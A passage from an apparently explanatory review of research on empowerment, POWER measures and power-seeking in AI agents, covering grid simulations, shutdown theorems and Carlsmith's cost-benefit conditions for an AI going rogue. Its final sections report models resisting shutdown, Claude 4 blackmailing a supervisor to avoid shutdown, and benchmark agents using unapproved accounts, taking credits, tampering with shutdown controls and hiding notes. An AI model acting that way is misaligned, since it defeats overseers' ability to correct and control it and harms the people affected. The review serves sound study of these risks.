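| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three. AvE has the same objective but did worse than an assistant that acted at random, so a good objective isn't enough if it is estimated poorly. An assistant that tried to infer the person's reward also did worse than the random one in the cramped room.

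Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants, especially when pursuing one goal rules out others. For example, parents of a young child have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't stop people from having children.

The room with the exit gives a more extreme case. Suppose a person at the centre wants to leave, and an assistant can lock the exit. If the assistant leaves it open, the person's two-step empowerment starts at 3.17 bits but drops permanently to zero once the person leaves. If the assistant locks it, the person can still reach eight squares and has 3 bits while the exit stays locked. An assistant that maximised the long-run total of the person's empowerment would therefore lock the person in. Counting the person's options outside could avoid this, but the assistant would then need a much better description of the world and a reason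 to count some differences in it more than others.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a more modest use, in an assistant that helps people write code. The assistant is a large language model, a program that predicts text. It completes the longest stretch of text whose probability, by its own estimate, stays above a set threshold, then hands control back to the person. With a threshold of 50%, it could fill in 68 words in a row if it gave each a probability of 99%, but it would stop before a word with a probability of 40%. This spares the person routine typing and leaves them the important design decisions.

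#### When one person's gain is another's loss

Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that kept moving, and boxes could block their way. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and measured empowerment three steps ahead under the players' actual behaviour. By their definition, the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the game than it would with an assistant that acts at random.

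| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% figure is for an assistant that infers the user's goal, not one that maximises empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

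The lower percentages are harder to interpret because any reduction counts, however small. An assistant that helped the bystander as often as it did harm could score close to 50%. The individual games provide clearer evidence. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another arranged boxes to make a narrow gap and stood in it. A third could have freed a bystander trapped in a corner by a box but left the box in place, because moving it would not have helped the user.

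None of these assistants had any information about the bystander's goal, and the bystander's options didn't count towards their reward, so they gained nothing from the bystander's loss itself. This is one way an agent can gain power at another's expense even when their goals don't conflict.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of people grows.

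The equal weights in that sum are also a choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests, to design an objective that covers everyone an AI system affects. The objective uses the goals people might have instead of inferring their current goals, which can change and are hard to identify.

Groups of agents can also share an interest in empowerment. Shah, Polani and colleagues extended the measure to more than one agent in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). They found that it produced characteristic patterns of organisation in a pair of agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock. In both cases the agents' movements depended on one another's, whereas the assistant on Yang and colleagues' grids could often do its job while ignoring the bystander.

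## Simulations that measure power across many goals

An agent that maximises empowerment has no goal beyond keeping its options open, but the argument about AI concerns agents that do have other goals. Turner and colleagues' POWER measures how well a state would serve many different goals, on average. In 2022 Edouard Harris and his colleagues calculated POWER for every cell of several small grids. Their maps show which positions would suit an agent with an unknown goal, but not where such agents go.

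### How to map POWER

On each grid, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Harris gave every cell an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and found the optimal policy by value iteration. This method starts with a guess at each cell's value, then repeatedly replaces it with the cell's reward plus γ times the highest value among the cells the agent could be in next, until the values stop changing. Each cell's POWER is the average of these values over many random goals, after the adjustments in Turner and colleagues' formula.

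The main example is a maze with 31 cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, with about the same amount at each, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, it was concentrated around a few cells near the middle. An agent at one outlying junction needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner, while an agent at a central junction is never more than seven steps from any cell. A 220-cell grid shaped like a robot's face gave the same pattern.

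Each map's colours run from its lowest value to its highest, so they show how the cells rank but not how much they differ. For a patient agent, the differences are small. An agent can always step to a neighbouring cell and carry on as if it had started there, so at γ = 0.99 two neighbouring cells can't differ by more than 1%. As γ approaches 1, every cell's POWER approaches 31/32, or about 0.97, because the agent can reach the best of the 31 cells from anywhere and the time it takes to get there hardly matters. Far-sighted agents would therefore gain little by winning a central cell in this maze. Harris suggests that such agents might compete for the few central cells, though he says the single-agent maps give only a hint of this.

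### Where the agents go

Harris reported the value of each cell, but not how often optimal agents enter it or stay there. For a very short-sighted agent, we can calculate both POWER and the probability of staying. If the agent can be in any of n cells after its next move, including its current one, its POWER is close to n/(n + 1), the average of the highest of n uniform rewards. It stays only if its current cell has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/n.

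| Position in the maze | Cells the agent can be in next | POWER | Chance that the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Corridor | 3 | 0.75 | 33% |
| Junction with three exits | 4 | 0.80 | 25% |

Agents are most likely to leave the cells with the most POWER. They aren't drawn to junctions either, so an agent in a corridor between a junction and a dead end is equally likely to go either way.

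A patient agent ends up at each of the 31 cells for 1/31 of goals, whether the cell is a central junction or a dead end. It probably passes through the central cells more often because they lie on many routes, whereas the inn on the town map was a detour. But passing through a junction on the way elsewhere is different from keeping options open. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has the most POWER, yet staying there is best for only 1/9 of patient agents, as in the room with the exit. The other 8/9 start by moving to a cell with less POWER.

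A reader raised the related problem that a machine built only to make paperclips might be useless for any other goal, yet most people would call it powerful if it were good enough at making them. Harris replied that such a machine would first gain POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware that would also suit a maker of thumbtacks or safety pins. It would then use up that POWER making paperclips and end with none. "None" is too strong, because with uniform rewards even a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. Harris proposed testing his account by plotting POWER along individual agents' paths to see whether it usually rises and then falls. That would show whether agents seek POWER on the way to their goals, which a map of average values can't.

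### Adding a second agent

Harris and Simon Suo then put two agents on the same grid, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. They describe the maze version in *Instrumental convergence* (2022), which is separate from the wiki article of that name. The calculation has three stages:

1. The human finds the best policy for each of many random goals while the AI moves at random.
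2. The human's policies stay fixed, and the AI finds the best policy for its own goal against each of them.
3. Harris and Suo calculate how well each agent does from every pair of positions, averaged over the goals.

The order reflects an assumption that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human's policies are effectively fixed. The human's POWER therefore measures how well those old policies work in a world that the AI has changed, whereas Turner and colleagues' definition assumes optimal play.

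Each agent can occupy any of 31 cells, so the maze has 961 pairs of positions. Harris and Suo compared the two agents' POWER across all of them using a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (what is good for one is bad for the other) to 1 (they rank every position alike). Agents with identical goals score 1. The table shows the results for unrelated goals.

| Discount rate γ | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
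|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative, even though the goals are uncorrelated. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". On a three-by-three grid the figure was about −0.5, and the agents' POWER stayed negatively correlated until their goals had a correlation of about 0.2. When the goals were identical, the human was slightly better off in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI made better use of the centre.

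Stopping the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects at the two discount rates. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they stood in adjacent cells, so both lost POWER. In one such position, the human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640. This gave both agents a reason to keep apart, which made the correlation less negative. For far-sighted agents, a dead-end corridor where the AI could trap the human mattered more. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in the corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block the exit. Evidence of this option appeared quite suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

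The map doesn't show how often the AI would block the corridor. A reader had asked about a car buyer who publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, giving up some of their own options to limit the seller's. Harris offered the corridor as a similar case, since the AI has to stand at the entrance to keep the human in. He said the AI preferred to keep its own options open in this case, but valued being able to block the human.

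### Why unrelated goals led to conflict

The negative correlations depend on how the agents' rewards are defined. Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every pair of positions, so each agent's reward depends on where the other one is. When the AI moves one step, the human faces a completely new set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and they could share cells, neither could affect the other. The correlation between their POWER across the 961 pairs of positions would then be exactly zero.

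A small example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose the human can move to either of two cells and cares only about the next step. If the AI can't move, the human gets the higher of two rewards, and the human's POWER is 2/3. If the AI can also move to either of two cells, each human move can lead to either of two rewards, depending on where the AI goes. The human can then only choose the move with the higher average reward, so the human's POWER drops to 37/60, or about 0.62.

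The human loses POWER here because it can't predict the AI's move, not because the AI is working against it. The AI's goal is unrelated to the human's, so the human's POWER would be 0.62 even if the AI moved at random. If the human could see the AI's move first, its POWER would return to 2/3. When the agents are very short-sighted, the human therefore prefers the AI to have few options, because that makes the AI more predictable. The AI already knows the human's fixed policy, which fits Harris and Suo's finding that the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood when the two could share cells.

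This explanation doesn't cover the blocked corridor, where the AI can take away the human's choices for as long as it likes. The reward assumption still matters there, because an AI that didn't care where the human stood would have much less reason to trap the human, though it might still want the human out of its way. The assumption isn't absurd, since real agents often care what others do, but "unrelated goals" here means goals that are very sensitive to the other agent's position.

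### Chess and the choice of goals

A comment about chess inspired the project. Its author pointed to chess programs that score positions at random and still tend to gain mobility, and argued that having more legal moves is useful whatever the goal. He added that in a variant where players try to get themselves checkmated, the first half of a game strongly resembles ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position to force either result. The programs choose moves for one random set of scores at a time, so researchers can count their choices, which the POWER maps don't allow. But positions such as the rook promotion show that extra moves don't help with every goal.

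Another reader asked how two-agent POWER would apply to chess or Go, where central pieces or good formations help a player respond to whatever the opponent does. Harris replied that it would not be very useful there, because it would model the game as a human playing a superintelligent AI. He suspected that if one side moved at random and the other had a range of goals about material, high-POWER positions would also have high mobility. Even if he is right, that result would tell us little about positions such as zugzwang, where the danger comes from an opponent who replies well.

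The choice of reward distribution also affects the maps. Harris and Suo point out that real rewards are sparser than the uniform ones they use and often follow power laws, in which a few rewards are far larger than the rest. Suppose one randomly chosen cell on the three-by-three grid has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. A very short-sighted agent then has a POWER of 0.56 at the centre and 0.33 in a corner, compared with 0.83 and 0.75 under uniform rewards, so the centre still ranks first but by a much wider margin.

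The ranking can change if some cells are more likely than others to be valuable. Suppose the single reward is equally likely to be in any of the four corners. POWER is then γ at the centre and (1 + 2γ + γ³)/4 in a corner. At γ = 0.5 the corner has more POWER (0.53 versus 0.50), and at γ = 0.9 the centre has more (0.90 versus 0.88). The corner has more whenever γ is below about 0.62, even though the centre has more exits and is closer to the rest of the grid.

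Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on a few examples from hundreds of experiments, rather than a systematic study. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI moves while the human is learning. They released their software, POWERplay, so that others could test such choices.

### Measuring what agents do

Harris and Suo measured the value of being in each state, which in Thorstad's terms is evidence for Goal Realization, not Goal Pursuit. Later writers have sometimes read more into their maps. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defines power-seeking as a tendency to move towards states that preserve options, and cites POWERplay as evidence that researchers have measured it on grids. Clark's argument relies less on the maps than this citation suggests, because it starts from an agent whose goal people might revoke, not from a random draw of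 goals. Clark also accepts that the direction of an incentive doesn't yield a prediction unless its size is known.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, come closer to counting choices. They generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions per state, including an action that left the agent where it was. For half of the environments, they calculated an optimal policy for random rewards at γ = 0.9. For the other half, they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed put, followed by the number of exits from the states it visited. The policies that looked more goal-directed stayed put less and reached more exits, as Xu and Rivera expected from Turner and colleagues' work.

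This shows that optimal policies keep more options open than random ones do, but it doesn't show that they choose actions for the options those actions preserve. An agent heading for a particular state has to keep moving until it gets there, and moving takes it past more exits. If every state can reach the best state and the agent can stay there, a very patient agent's optimal policy stays put in just one of the ten states, while a random policy stays put in at least 2.5 on average. A more direct test would compare, for each goal, the action that leads to the most POWER with the optimal action.

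With two or more agents, Yang and colleagues measured how a trained assistant affected a bystander by adding up the bystander's empowerment along the paths that the players took. Harris and Suo's correlations instead give every pair of positions equal weight, including pairs that the agents may rarely reach. Yang and colleagues also proved that the bystander must lose empowerment overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user but harm the bystander so much more often than a random assistant would that the losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. For example, five extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits outweigh gains of up to 1 bit.

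The harm on the same layouts depended heavily on the assistant's objective, so an observer can't predict from the layout alone whether one agent will disempower another without knowing something about the agent's goal. The users and bystanders in these experiments followed fixed policies, as did the human in Harris and Suo's study, so neither study shows what happens when people learn to respond.

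## Trained AI systems: what the evidence lets us predict

Most of the theorems and simulations concern agents that find the best policy for a goal they already have. Engineers instead build AI systems by training a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs. They change those numbers gradually so that the network scores better on training tasks. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what the system does. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and Turner and colleagues left applying their theorems to learned policies for later work.

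### Agents that a new goal can redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

The simplified Pac-Man example has three endings: death to a ghost on the left, or a cherry or an apple on the right. A goal could give these the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

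| Goal | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| Goal 1, ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| Goal 1, ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| Goal 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| Goal 2, ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| Goal 2, ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Each goal that favours death yields two that favour survival, and all six are different, so twice as many goals favour survival as favour death. The general theorem works the same way. Suppose that whenever a procedure favours outcomes A over outcomes B, n rearrangements of its goal make it favour B. If the procedure could receive all those rearranged goals, and no two of them are the same, every orbit contains at least n times as many goals that favour B as favour A.

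The agent doesn't have to be good at achieving its goal. One that picks its best ending 60% of the time, and each of the others 20% of the time, is still more likely to survive than to die under four of the six goals. The same is true of an agent that always picks its worst ending. An agent that picks an ending at random also meets the condition, because two of the three endings involve survival, but one that always goes left does not.

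This breadth makes the theorem harder to avoid, but it also limits what we can infer from it. The random agent usually survives because most of the possible endings come after staying alive, not because it is trying to keep its options open. The theorem also depends on which goals the agent could receive. If its designers would only ever use the two goals that favour the ghost, it is no longer true that most of the agent's possible goals favour survival.

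### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose every first move except down is fatal. Going down is then best for most goals about where the player ends up, because it is the only way to survive. But if each goal instead gives a separate reward to each first action, going down is best for only one goal in five. Whether survival is best for most goals therefore depends on whether the goals concern actions or outcomes.

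Next, they consider goals that reward whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, so most of these goals favour leaving. If the player could reach 50 screens inside the room and 5,000 only outside it, at least 100 times as many goals would favour leaving as staying.

Designers don't normally reward individual screens, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch or amulet that the player holds at the end. The result now depends on the learning algorithm. An older algorithm, DQN, never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can send its agents elsewhere. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If its agent stays in the first room with a key, the reward for a key must be higher than for a sword, so swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave. The agent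 can also finish with both items, so a fully competent one would leave whenever both rewards are positive.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. They speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power over the world under most reward settings, although they say their results don't prove that people will build such agents. The game offers limited support for this, because most of the treasure is outside the first room and leaving it is part of playing well.

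A training process that can steer an agent towards many outcomes can also steer it towards the one its designers want. Suppose an agent can end a game at any of a million steps, and each possible goal rewards stopping at exactly one of them. At step 436, carrying on is better than stopping under all but 436 of the goals, but that doesn't make it hard to train an agent to stop there.

### Goals that fit the training

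Designers choose the reward, but they can't directly choose what a system learns from it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game where an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

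Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that must choose between shutting down and carrying on in a situation unlike its training. The training rewards don't constrain the rewards for these new states, so rearranging the new rewards produces another goal compatible with training. If a patient agent prefers shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state it could revisit makes it carry on. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or at least 90% of them when there are nine states.

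Their model also makes shutdown unattractive in a way that Turner and colleagues' did not. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but the reward for any other place on every visit. Suppose there is one place where the agent could stay for good, and γ is 0.99. Staying is worth 100 times that place's reward, so if both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is better for only 1 goal in 200. If the agent kept collecting the shutdown reward forever, shutdown would be better for half of goals.

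This depends on the assumption that no reward is negative. If rewards are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, shutdown is again better for half of the goals, because an agent that would otherwise receive negative rewards forever does best to shut down.

Krakovna and Kramar's other simplifying assumptions are that the agent learns a goal, that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. They ask for further work on how likely these assumptions are to hold.

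The assumption of a random pick is the hardest to defend, and CoinRun is evidence against it. The agent there carried over a simple rule from the old levels instead of attaching arbitrary values to the new ones. If trained systems generally do this, their behavior in new situations depends on which rule they carry over. A system that has learned to follow its operator's instructions will accept shutdown in many new situations, while one that has learned to finish its task whatever happens will not. The last assumption also fails in many ordinary cases. For example, a system asked to stop halfway through a familiar coding task can easily return to states like those in its training.

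### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his 2019 post introducing the theory to a wider audience. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of model the theorems use.) He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

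His reason was that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning. The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, but in training the reward is a signal for adjusting the network. Turner and Tadepalli explain that this signal affects how the network behaves in new situations but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward there. Similarly, a child whose parents praise piano practice may come to love music rather than praise.

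Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal agents in an online exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Ngo thought it was a mistake to consider optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power. An optimal human, for instance, would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, and we can learn nothing about actual people from that. Ngo also pointed out that he could make useful claims about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, even though he knew almost nothing about optimal StarCraft.

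Turner replied that optimal agents are a simpler case to understand first. He couldn't say how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could confidently predict that Kasparov wouldn't let Turner checkmate him in two moves. In the same way, if people can see that an agent can achieve most goals more easily by staying switched on, a superintelligent agent will see it too.

Ngo answered that the goals agents learn may be very different from the reward functions we can write down. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing ones that plan for consequences. In that case, almost any reward would produce agents that do well in training without developing a drive for power. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He still thought the theorems might be relevant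 to goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

The Kasparov example supports a narrower claim than Turner wanted. We can rule out a blunder because we know that Kasparov wants to win, but we don't know what goal a trained system has.

### From shutdown to catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

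One of his objections is that Turner and colleagues shift premises. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would set out to gain power over humanity, but a theorem about shutdown concerns a later step, when an agent is already doing something harmful and people try to stop it. The theorems about POWER don't show that agents would seek power over humanity either, because an agent that wants to save whales or benefit humanity also does better from a position that suits its goal.

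Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranged goals do not motivate the agent. He imagines an agent on the eight-state map that values the dead end at 3 and nothing else above 2. Most rearrangements of these values would send it left or right, but the agent acts on the values it has. He compares it to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. If one outcome is given a high value and the other a low value, robbery gets the high value in half of the possible arrangements. If we add blackmail and murder, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the arrangements, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

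A defender can answer that the count is for an observer who doesn't know the agent's values, and that training may leave some of those values unsettled. Krakovna and Kramar argue this way. The answer is good when a system could easily have learned many different goals, but poor when training makes some goals far more likely than others. Thorstad expects training to favor some goals in this way more often as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

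He accepts that training can go wrong. One agent was rewarded for minimising the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such examples rely on very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how it would behave, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task and the tools to carry it out.

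In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo argues that a capable system with far-reaching goals that people don't share would behave well in training for as long as it expected a penalty for misbehaving. The high rewards it earned would reinforce those goals, and it would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. If so, observers can't rule out power-seeking just because they haven't seen it during training. But the argument assumes the system already has such goals, so it doesn't show how likely training is to produce them.

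A drive for resources could also arise without any calculation about options. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If a company rewards a system both for serving customers and for holding cash, the system may learn to value cash even when the company no longer needs it. This reason to expect hoarding depends on what the designers chose to reward, not on how many random goals favour it.

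### When seeking power pays

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to specify when an AI system would go rogue, meaning that it seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend. He thinks that writers, including himself, have often left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. His conditions fall into three groups:

- Agency: the system makes plans, acts on them consistently and considers plans that involve going rogue.
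- Motivation: it cares about the consequences of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stolen computing power.
- Incentives: going rogue is better, by the system's own standards, than the best alternative.

Carlsmith expects future systems to meet the first two conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AI agents that can carry out long projects. He is much less sure about incentives. We can write his account of them as a comparison. The system should go rogue if

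pG + (1 − p)F > N,

where p is the chance of success, G is the value of success after subtracting whatever the system dislikes about the way there, F is the value of trying and failing, and N is the value of the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.

In Carlsmith's example, an employee believes she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company. Suppose her present life is worth 60 to her, a life on the run with the money is worth 100, her dislike of lying and stealing reduces that by 20, and getting caught is worth 0. The theft is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40, so she should stay honest, although the money would help with many of her goals. Stealing would be the better choice only if her chance of success were above 75%. If she found a way to get the money that didn't trouble her conscience, the threshold would fall to 60%.

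People can influence the decision in several ways. Security measures lower p, training that makes a system averse to deception lowers G, and giving it acceptable ways to pursue its goals raises N. Carlsmith argues that safety researchers have focused too much on extremes, such as systems that people could trust with any amount of power, and too little on combining partial measures like these.

The case for takeover is strongest when a superintelligent system could succeed very easily and in many ways. It could then almost ignore F, and could probably find a route that avoided whatever it disliked. Going rogue would be the better option if success were even slightly better than N. This is close to Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power. Carlsmith considers such a situation disturbingly plausible if AI progress is very fast, but not inevitable, since other advanced systems could keep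 the most capable one in check. People would then depend on those other systems, which might also go rogue.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone less likely to press it. Under Thornley's assumptions, the agent will reliably interfere if it even slightly prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered.

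Suppose a system values carrying on at 10 and shutdown at 8, and interfering lowers the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. Interfering then gains it 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in expected value. A system indifferent to interfering will do it, but one whose aversion to interfering exceeds 0.8 will not. Designers can therefore prevent interference without making the system prefer shutdown, as long as its aversion outweighs the gain, which is harder to achieve when the gain is large. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an earlier report by Carlsmith, allows that training systems not to seek power might not be very hard if people actively try, since human evolution involved no such effort. But he still expected systems that plan in pursuit of harmful objectives to show some power-seeking by default.

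### Why option-keeping might not protect people

Some writers use the same heuristic to make the reassuring prediction that an agent that keeps its options open should preserve humanity. They argue that even a superintelligent agent can't foresee everything that will matter to it, so it should avoid irreversible steps. Human extinction is irreversible, and it would deprive the agent of ideas, technologies and ways of life that it might not produce alone.

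As with the dam in the wild valley, waiting is better only if the agent expects to gain more from what it learns than it loses by the delay. Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips thinks there is a 1% chance that people will one day have an idea worth 10 units to it. Preserving people is then worth 0.1 units to the agent on average. If they use land and energy that it could turn into 1 unit of paperclips, it expects to get more paperclips by not preserving them.

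People can also take options away from an agent, most obviously by switching it off. Gallow found it unclear whether removing humans would leave an agent with more choices or fewer. Some defenders of the reassuring view accept that an agent would lose its reason to protect people if people closed off more futures than they opened, and that nobody knows how to measure whether they do.

An agent could also preserve the option without preserving much that people value. It might keep a few thousand people in a reserve, or store human DNA and a large library. The assistant that locked the exit to protect a person's empowerment made a similar mistake. The prediction fails as a general rule for the same reason as the prediction of takeover, which is that something can be useful to an agent without being better than the alternatives.

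### Shutdown tests

Language models can now run programs and edit files, so researchers can see what they do when something threatens to interrupt a task. Thorstad reviews an experiment that he considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

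OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the test, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Staying on served their task, because they couldn't finish the problems after shutdown. When the experimenters told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the experimenters made it clear that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

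Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That conclusion is fair for the versions that told models to comply, but without that instruction all three models resisted at similar rates. The wording's large effect suggests that many models were trying to follow instructions that seemed to conflict.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found further evidence for this explanation. They strengthened the shutdown instruction and told three leading models to comply by continuing to request problems. The models stopped resisting, even when told that they were being shut down so they could be deleted and replaced with a more capable system. A model acting to preserve itself would have had more reason to resist after being told this. The result makes self-preservation a poor explanation of the original behaviour, though it doesn't rule out self-preservation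 in other models or settings.

In another experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a model in a role-play test may be playing a fictional character, and that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

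### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from routine computer work. The basic version contains no dramatic threats. Each of the seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut that usually breaks the rules, and four of the tasks concern resources or continued operation.

| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use another account with special access |
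| Prevent a budget shortfall from slowing cloud services | Scale services and request an extension | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Finish analyses before a virtual machine closes | Request more time or submit the work | Tamper with the controls that shut the machine down |
| Resolve support tickets and leave notes for the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Hide notes for future sessions |

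Each task has eight versions. The baseline forbids the shortcut and leaves the official route open. The others change one thing at a time, such as whether someone is monitoring the model, how clear the rule is or how much is at stake. One version permits the shortcut, another permits it but makes it useless, and a third forbids it and blocks the official route. A program then checks from the state of the computer whether the model took the shortcut, so the main score doesn't rely on the model's account of its reasons.

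Ten models attempted every version of every task three times, a total of 1,680 runs. They took a shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two of Google's Gemini models produced 57 of these cases, a rate of 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for nearly 85% of the cases. A prediction about "AI agents" in general would miss most of this variation.

Blocking the official route had the clearest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The total of 86 cases also implies that models did not use the shortcut in at least 70% of the runs where the official route was blocked. Some may not have found it, but many apparently accepted failure rather than break the rule.

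This supports the idea that models sometimes take forbidden steps because those steps are useful. It gives less support to the idea that they collect resources or stay in operation to keep their options open, because the extra shortcuts appeared when a model needed them to finish a particular task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "instrumental convergence behaviour" to label the action without assuming a particular cause, and they include some shortcuts that don't strictly fall under the thesis.

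Their low overall rate fits the findings of Hopman and colleagues, who saw little scheming in realistic scenarios but a strong effect from prompts that encouraged models to act as independent agents. The two studies measured different behaviours, so we can't compare the rates directly. Both suggest that a high rate in a test designed to provoke a model may be a poor estimate of how often it would act that way in ordinary use.

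### Looking for a preference for survival

A model could also prefer its own survival when survival doesn't help with any task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for this in logical inconsistencies between a model's decisions. One way to do this is to have the model decide twice, on the same facts, whether to replace a piece of software, first as the system that might be replaced and then as the replacement. If it recommends keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its role has affected its judgement. This test avoids the conflict between a task and a shutdown instruction that complicated the maths experiment.

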